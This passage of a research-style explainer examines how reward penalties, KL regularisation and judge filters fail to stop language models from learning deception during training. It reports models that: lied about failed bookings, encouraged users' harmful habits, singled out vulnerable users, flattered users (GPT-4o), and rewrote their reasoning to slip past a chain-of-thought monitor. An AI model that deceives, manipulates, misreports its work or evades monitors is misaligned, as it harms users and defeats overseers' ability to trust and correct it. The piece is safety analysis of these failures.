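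They also propose a less wasteful use, in which the developer uses the stopping point to decide when to collect more information about the true reward. For a penalty, that would mean labelling fresh responses and retraining the detector before continuing. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes evidence that retraining reward models on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but with smaller gains each time. Retraining detectors may well have a similar effect.

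### Separate targets for the reward and the penalty

A penalised reward has two parts, and there is no reason to expect both to stop being useful at the same time. Adding them together also lets a policy offset a loss on one with a gain on the other. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of training an AI agent, describes a reward that added points for good working habits, such as avoiding redundant steps, to points for a correct answer. The agent earned the points for habits whether or not its answer was correct, so it could neglect correctness. A penalty fails in the same way if the original reward outweighs it.

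Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) replace the fixed weights with targets in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply matched the wording of the original human reply, and the other whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged several other automatic measures of text quality and variety.

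When they optimised either reward alone without a KL penalty, the quality score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at which the score peaked that reward's proxy point. Because the two rewards were correlated, the best combination of values differed from the two separate proxy points, so they estimated it by fitting a surface to the results of all the runs.

Their most successful method keeps the policy as close as possible to the reference model while requiring both rewards to hit their proxy points. During training, the weight on each reward rises when that reward is below target and falls when it is above. The method gave better quality than ordinary PPO with fixed weights and remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. The targets had to be accurate, though. Setting them 10% too high made the policy overoptimise, and setting them 10% too low gave faster progress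 at first but a lower final score.

For an anti-manipulation penalty, the natural constraint is a cap on the detector's average score. The penalty weight λ would rise whenever the policy exceeded the cap, so the original reward could not outweigh the penalty for long. But the cap does nothing about evasion, because if the policy switches to lies that the detector misses, the average score drops below the cap and λ falls.

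A target for the original reward may offer better protection. In the worked example, every lie scores one point more than the truth before the penalty, so the average original reward is 1 plus the share of lies. Holding that average at 1.05 would hold deception at 5%, no matter how many lies the detector missed. Real rewards also depend on usefulness, so the same cap would make the model less useful, and the developer would still need an independent measure of deception to set it. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a version with caps on both rewards, but it did worse than their other constrained methods, which they attributed to unstable training.

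The work needed to find proxy points is another obstacle. The method used ten preliminary runs, although a variant that searched for the points during a single, longer run also did well. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applies the method to a single reward model, repeats the search several times and keeps the most conservative proxy point it finds. All these versions need some access to the true measure, which is as hard to obtain for manipulation here as it is when choosing n.

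### Training on users' ratings

The closest experiment on manipulation itself shows how misleading an apparently sensible stopping signal can be. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users in four settings:

- In **therapy talk**, a user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or drug use, and wants support for it.
- In **booking assistance**, the model tries to book a ticket or table for the user, but the booking system returns an error that the user cannot see.
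- In **action advice**, a user is unsure whether to do something risky for the first time.
- In **political questions**, a user with strong views asks about a divisive topic.

Another language model wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations, so the policy could not succeed by memorising them. A second model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the highest-rated sixteenth counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The policy then trained on these with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), which learns from single responses marked good or bad instead of from pairs. The updated policy held the next round.

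Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. In therapy conversations, the model stopped mentioning the consequences of a harmful habit and encouraged it instead. When helping with bookings, it claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, talked users out of booking, or carried on as if no error had occurred. When advising users about a harmful action, it left out the risks, and users took the action far more often. The model already agreed with users' politics before training, and it came to agree with even the most extreme views. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

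The speed surprised Williams and colleagues, because the starting model had safety training and KTO finds new behaviour only through random sampling. Repeated selection may explain part of the speed, because its effect compounds over rounds, as in retraining on best-of-n winners. In their experiments, copying the top sixteenth of conversations could make a behaviour up to 16 times as common in each round.

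They evaluated the version with the highest ratings, assuming a developer could track overall user feedback and pause training when it peaked. But the harmful behaviour raised the ratings, so this rule stops training close to the point where manipulation gets the highest ratings.

The settings are artificial in ways that favour manipulation. For example, the booking system always fails, and in the action-advice setting, users who take a harmful action then have a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how often it would.

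### A vulnerable minority

Further runs on therapy talk used a more realistic mix of users, in which only some rewarded encouragement of a harmful habit and the others preferred honest advice. The model received a short profile of each user, and the profiles of the first group mentioned traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

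The clue did not have to be related to vulnerability. In one variant, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster than when their profiles described them as gullible. In another, the two groups had identical profiles and opening messages, so the model could tell them apart only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with other users.

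This makes a stopping signal based on averages unreliable. If the model harms every user in a vulnerable 2%, a random sample of 100 conversations has a 13% chance of including none of them, and even a measured harm rate of 2% may look acceptable. An average KL limit has the same weakness, but reviewers could use a log of the divergence for each prompt to find the affected users without having to guess which trait the model had picked up on.

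The problem did not show up in standard tests. On two sycophancy benchmarks and one for toxic language, the trained models often scored no worse than the original. With 2% of users vulnerable, their scores were no different from the original's. Williams and colleagues also mixed general safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. A developer who used those benchmarks to decide when to stop training would have been falsely reassured.

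The model's written reasoning was more informative but hard to interpret. When a model trained with 10% vulnerable users was prompted to explain its motives before replying, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. The reasoning also quite often expressed a willingness to manipulate the user for that purpose. A monitor that accepted the stated motives would pass many of these replies. The prompt pushed the model unusually hard to reflect on its reasons, so its ordinary reasoning might reveal less.

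### What the filters let through

Filtering seems to avoid the need for a stopping signal, because the policy gets no reward for conversations that a judge rejects. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tried four versions. The first asked whether the replies were harmful, and the second gave the judge a long list of principles. The third asked for a harm score from 1 to 5 and removed any conversation above 2. The fourth asked the same question as the first but kept rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

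Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four versions was clearly best. Using the 5-point score together with negative examples did not combine their advantages. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking at all, which earned good ratings and passed the judge.

The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge worked, and the conversations it accepted were much less harmful than the model's average output. Yet a model trained only on these borderline conversations still produced clearly harmful replies.

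In a simple picture of how this might happen, replies vary in how strongly they encourage a bad habit, users give higher ratings to stronger encouragement, and the judge rejects anything above a certain line. The best-rated replies that remain are just below the line. Training moves the policy towards them, but its replies still vary, so if they spread evenly around that level, about half will cross the line. The judge removes those from the next round of training, but this does not push the policy back. A stricter line would shift all the replies towards weaker encouragement, but it would also discard more data. Keeping rejected conversations as negative examples should push the policy back, though it brought no clear improvement in the experiments.

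In booking assistance and action advice, the judge missed much of the harm, so manipulative conversations stayed in the training data. This happened in booking assistance even though the judge had access to the hidden error and the judge's instructions listed concealing errors as an example of deception. A penalty based on the same judge would have the same weakness.

GPT-4o-mini also produced most of the measurements that revealed this steering. As an evaluator, it answered narrower questions, including whether the assistant was nudging the user not to book. This suggests that a held-out judge can be the same model if it gets a more specific question. But someone has to think of that question, and Williams and colleagues could because they had read the conversations. The action-advice result is more reliable because it is a count of how often simulated users took the harmful action, not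 a judge's opinion of the replies.

In some settings, developers could use the filter's records as a signal to stop training. In most of those settings, the judge rejected a large share of conversations, and a developer who saw that could have stopped and investigated. The signal would be weakest for behaviour the judge accepted, such as the steering in booking assistance.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws a similar conclusion from the wider literature. It describes mixed success in training models not to manipulate, and warns that rewarding truthful output can inadvertently reward subtler deception. It adds that monitoring is difficult because manipulation is hard to define.

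### Rounds, KL strength and later work

Williams and colleagues did not test whether stronger restraint would have reduced harm. They set KTO's β to 0.1 in most runs and report no comparison of different values. They tracked harm round by round but did not compare stopping rules. Since harm grew over the rounds, stopping sooner would presumably have reduced both the harm and the gain in ratings. They also tried conversations of up to ten steps, where manipulation might be expected to build up, but training was so unstable that the model did not become noticeably more harmful than it did with one or two steps.

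Three papers from 2026 address related questions. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* trains for persuasion and compares ways of reducing misconduct without losing persuasiveness. It covers distorted and coercive persuasion as well as deception. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* reports that safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour depending on how the environment is designed, which fits the mixed results from adding safety data. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. It is unclear whether any later work has varied the KL coefficient or the number of rounds in a setting like this one.

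The experiment would not be difficult to extend, because the code is public and the main model has only 8 billion parameters. Researchers could repeat the filtered runs at several values of β, save the model after every round, and score each saved version separately for vulnerable and other users, using a judge that had no part in the filtering. They could then check whether any signal available during training would have identified the right round to stop.

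## Do current training runs stay within the limits that were tested?

Many current training runs do not stay within the tested limits. Published recipes for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often set the KL coefficient far below the values that kept policies honest in the lie-detector experiments, and some omit the KL term. Other recipes report a coefficient within the tested range, but the same coefficient can constrain a policy strongly or hardly at all, depending on how the developer measures divergence.

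### Recipes that shrink or drop the KL term

Reasoning models learn largely through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer instead of a reward model, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for this kind of training, removes the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of thought can move far from its starting point anyway. It also replaces the reward model, which policies tend to exploit, with a rule that gives 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for anything else.

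These two choices make sense together, because a KL limit matters less when the reward is exact. Adding a lie detector's score would make the reward partly a proxy again, with no KL term to keep the policy from exploiting the detector's errors. DAPO does clip its updates, but many small updates can add up to a large change. *FIPO* (2026), a later method for training longer reasoning, uses DAPO as its main baseline, so training without a KL penalty was still standard enough to build on a year later.

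Exploration is another reason for changing the term. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) argues that the usual KL divergence confines a policy to reasoning that the reference model could already produce, which limits how much it can improve. The paper proposes using forward KL, which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's:

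KL(π_ref ‖ π) = average over y drawn from π_ref of log( π_ref(y) / π(y) )

Forward KL would protect less well against rare evasions than the usual reverse KL. Suppose one in a million of the reference model's responses is a certain kind of undetected lie. A policy that tells such lies half the time has a reverse KL of at least 6.2 nats from the reference model, but its forward KL can be as low as 0.69 nats. If the lie were even rarer in the reference model, the minimum reverse KL would rise but the minimum forward KL would barely change, because forward KL is an average over the reference model's responses, and almost none of those are lies of this kind.

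There are also reasons to keep a KL term. *APO* (2025) compares models that handle both images and text, trained with and without a KL penalty. Those without it did better on a visual maths test for most of training but later got worse, while those with it kept improving. The models without the penalty also did consistently worse on general benchmarks, which the paper attributes to forgetting. A model that forgets general knowledge might also lose the honesty it learned in earlier training, although *APO* did not test for that.

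In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the KL term made GRPO's error rise during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. These small models were trained from scratch and had no reference model, so the KL term, with a coefficient of 0.04, penalized divergence from a recent snapshot of the policy. This kind of penalty steadies training but does not limit how far the policy eventually drifts from an honest starting point.

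Some recipes keep a KL penalty. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) used a coefficient of 0.1 for the RLVR stage of a 32-billion-parameter model, and Target Policy Optimization used 0.001 on school maths problems. *Tulu 3* (2024) found that lower coefficients led to more divergence and typically to lower average scores, although in one comparison the run that diverged furthest scored best. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (October 2026) still included a KL penalty towards the reference model in its definition of the RLVR objective.

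| Training | Source of the reward | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Cundy and Gleave | Reward model, labels assisted by a lie detector | 0 to 0.5, usually 0.1 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter Llama | Reward model, labels assisted by a lie detector | Adjusted during training, medians 0.09 to 0.20 |
| *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 32-billion-parameter model | Verifiable answers | 0.1 |
| *Target Policy Optimization*, school maths | Verifiable answers | 0.001 |
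| *DAPO* | Verifiable answers | None |

### Why the coefficients are hard to compare

The original version of GRPO calculates KL divergence at each token, whereas Cundy and Gleave calculated it over the whole response. If a recipe averages the divergence over the L tokens of a response, a coefficient of β has the same effect as β/L applied to the total. For a 500-token response, a coefficient of 0.1 on the average would restrain the policy only as much as 0.0002 on the total. In Cundy and Gleave's sweep with the weaker detector, coefficients below 0.05 were too low to prevent widespread lying, and at 0.001 every response followed the same template.

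Cundy and Gleave's sweep supports reading their figure as a total. If it were an average over 50 tokens, their strongest penalty, 0.5, would amount to 0.01 on the total. The exact solution would then make a lie that scored one point more than the truth e¹⁰⁰ times as likely relative to the truth. If the penalty applied to the total, the factor would be only 7.4. They found that deception fell as the penalty grew stronger, which fits the smaller factor better.

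The scale of the rewards also matters. The exact solution depends on R/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. DAPO's rewards for correct and incorrect answers are two points apart, while Cundy and Gleave's labelling scheme puts an undetected lie one point above the truth. The same coefficient would therefore restrain a policy half as much under DAPO's rewards.

GRPO complicates this further by rescaling rewards within each group of responses to a standard deviation of one. Suppose that seven of eight responses receive the same reward and the eighth, an undetected lie, receives slightly more. After rescaling, the lie's reward is 2.6 standard deviations above the group's average, whether it was originally higher by one point or a hundredth of a point. If the KL penalty is a separate term that is not rescaled, as in the GRPO baseline of *Target Policy Optimization*, shrinking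 the reward for a successful lie would help much less than the exact solution predicts. Only removing the lie's extra reward entirely would reliably stop it from being reinforced.

### Per token or per response

Divergences, like coefficients, are hard to compare. Hollinsworth and colleagues concede that their target of 0.15 may be smaller than the divergence in extremely aggressive training runs, but say it is larger than 0.075, the final figure they cite from *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. They give no unit for either number.

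Olmo 3's figure of 0.075 nats is probably an average per token, not a total for a whole response. During reinforcement learning, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 34.4% to 68.1%. By the inequality for sets of responses, a change that large requires a divergence of at least 0.24 nats per response on those prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model's smaller gains would have needed only about 0.05, so the scores alone do not rule out a total. But these models write long chains of thought, and the evaluations allow up to 32,768 tokens. A total of 0.075 nats spread over thousands of tokens would mean that training had hardly changed the model.

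The evidence is mixed on whether the 0.15 target is an average per token or a total. As calculated earlier, the rise in deception in one run would use up a total of 0.15 nats by itself, which suggests an average. But Hollinsworth and colleagues chose the target to overlap with the range in Cundy and Gleave's experiments and compare the two sets of coefficients directly, which suggests a total.

The table shows how much depends on this, assuming 50 tokens for a lie-detector response and 10,000 for a reasoning response.

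| | Nats per response if the figure is a total | Nats per response if it is an average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Lie-detector training, 0.15 | 0.15 | 7.5 |
| Olmo 3, 0.075 | 0.075 | 750 |

If both figures are averages, the reasoning model moved half as far per token as the lie-detector policies but a hundred times as far per response. The bounds on undetected deception depend on the divergence per response. At 0.075 nats, a kind of lie that made up 1% of the reference model's responses could grow to at most about 7%. At 750 nats, the inequality rules out nothing of practical interest, because it would allow a response with a starting probability of one in 10³²⁵ to become certain.

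Most of the 750 nats could come from changes in how the model works through problems, so the figure doesn't imply that long reasoning makes a model deceptive. But a developer could not use it as evidence that the model had stayed honest.

The average KL per token can also be small when a few tokens change decisively. *FIPO* describes a 2025 analysis in which reinforcement learning left the model's output distribution the same at more than 98% of generation steps and changed it only at a few critical tokens. If an average of 0.075 nats per token were concentrated in 2% of the tokens, those tokens would average 3.75 nats each. That is enough to raise the probability of a choice from about 2% in the reference model to 100%. In a 50-token answer about whether a product has a fault, 2% is one token, and changing it could be enough to change the answer from "yes" to "no".

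Measuring divergence only on the final answer would not solve the problem for a reasoning model. The total splits into two parts:

KL(reasoning and answer) = KL(reasoning) + average KL(answer, given the reasoning)

Suppose training leads the policy to plan a lie in its reasoning, and the reference model, given the same reasoning, would also tell that lie. The KL divergence of the answer given the reasoning would be close to zero, even though the user now receives a lie that the reference model would rarely have told after its own reasoning. To catch this, a developer would have to compare the answers each model gives after its own reasoning.

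### Preference learning before longer reinforcement learning

The lie-detector experiments tested preference learning, which Hollinsworth and colleagues say is a shrinking part of post-training because RLVR has been successful. They call extending their method to RLVR a natural next step. They also did not study reasoning models. Long chains of thought might make deception harder to detect in those models, although a monitor that reads the reasoning could complement a probe.

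Both studies used short responses. Cundy and Gleave limited the policy to 103 tokens and penalised responses that had not finished by then. Hollinsworth and colleagues dropped examples longer than 500 tokens, or 750 when the model wrote its own training text. Their probe reads activations at the last token of a response, and how well that works after thousands of tokens of reasoning is still unknown.

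Current recipes still use preference learning, though. *Olmo 3* starts by imitating written examples, then applies DPO and finally RLVR, which brought larger gains after DPO than directly after imitation. A developer could therefore use a lie detector to label the preference data and then continue with ordinary RLVR. That final stage would not penalize deception, so the policy could lose some of the honesty it had learned.

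*Tulu 3* reports a somewhat encouraging result for this order. RLVR that started after DPO reached the same verifiable reward with less divergence than RLVR that started straight after imitation. The paper attributes this to how good each starting model already was at the maths problems. A model with strong skills and honest habits before RLVR might therefore drift less from both, but the experiment measured only the skills.

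The last stage can also be long. The Olmo 3 team trained its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model for 750 steps, then extended the run to 2,300, stopping because computing resources were limited even though performance was still rising. If divergence grew with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the extension would have multiplied it by about nine. Over the extension, the model's score on a test of general chat fell from 74.2 to 69.1, while its score on a set of safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6. However, the safety tests were not specific to deception, and the reward did not include a lie detector.

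The experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues comes closer to current practice because it used RLVR with a deception probe in the reward. Either enough KL regularisation or a suitable penalty weight prevented evasion. A developer who follows DAPO and drops the KL term would have to rely on the penalty weight. This protection is limited, because a larger weight does nothing about lies that the probe misses.

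### How a reward change made GPT-4o sycophantic

A safeguard can also fail without the model fooling any detector. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become markedly sycophantic. In May, OpenAI reported that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

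The new rewards had outweighed the safeguard. A small change in a reward's weight can be enough to cause this. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering answer half a point below a candid one, while user ratings score it one point above. If the developer adds the ratings with a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer still scores 0.1 less overall. With a weight of 0.6, it scores 0.1 more. The table shows how the exact solution would change the odds of flattery against candour.

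| KL coefficient (β) | Weight of 0.4 on user ratings | Weight of 0.6 on user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | multiplied by 0.37 | multiplied by 2.7 |
| 0.01 | multiplied by 0.00005 | multiplied by 22,000 |

At the lower coefficient, a small change to the mix of rewards makes the policy go from almost never flattering to almost always flattering. A trend towards weaker KL penalties would therefore make mistakes in weighting the rewards more harmful, even with a perfect detector. OpenAI did not report how strongly it had regularised the update, so the calculation can illustrate the mechanism but not reconstruct the incident.

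A developer can fix an outweighed penalty by changing the weights, provided that tests reveal the problem before release. OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-launch tests had not specifically tracked sycophancy, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Williams and colleagues had already seen such ratings produce harmful flattery in simulation.

### What developers disclose

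Developers have said more about whether they use monitors in training than about how hard they optimise against them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained a reasoning model with a penalty on chains of thought that showed a plan to exploit the reward. According to Cundy and Gleave, the model's reasoning changed to avoid triggering the monitor. The penalty put pressure directly on the monitored text, whereas the lie-detector experiments applied pressure only through labels. Nevertheless, this is the clearest published case in which a major developer penalised signs of misconduct in training and the model learned to hide them.

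The GPT-5 system card does not give the weight of its sycophancy penalty or how far the model moved from its reference. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview among reports of models that exploit rewards on coding tasks, and of models that fabricate actions or deceive strategically when that helps them reach a goal. These reports are a reason to doubt that verifiable rewards remove the problem. A program can confirm that code passes its tests, but a policy may exploit the tests or misreport what it did.

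OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish KL coefficients or final divergences for their largest models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models were trained within the tested range. To interpret a single figure such as 0.075, they would also need to know the typical response length, whether the figure is a total or an average, and which earlier model it was measured from. Measurements of deception before and after reinforcement learning, made with a detector that was not used in training, would be more informative because they would show how deception changed without using divergence as a proxy.
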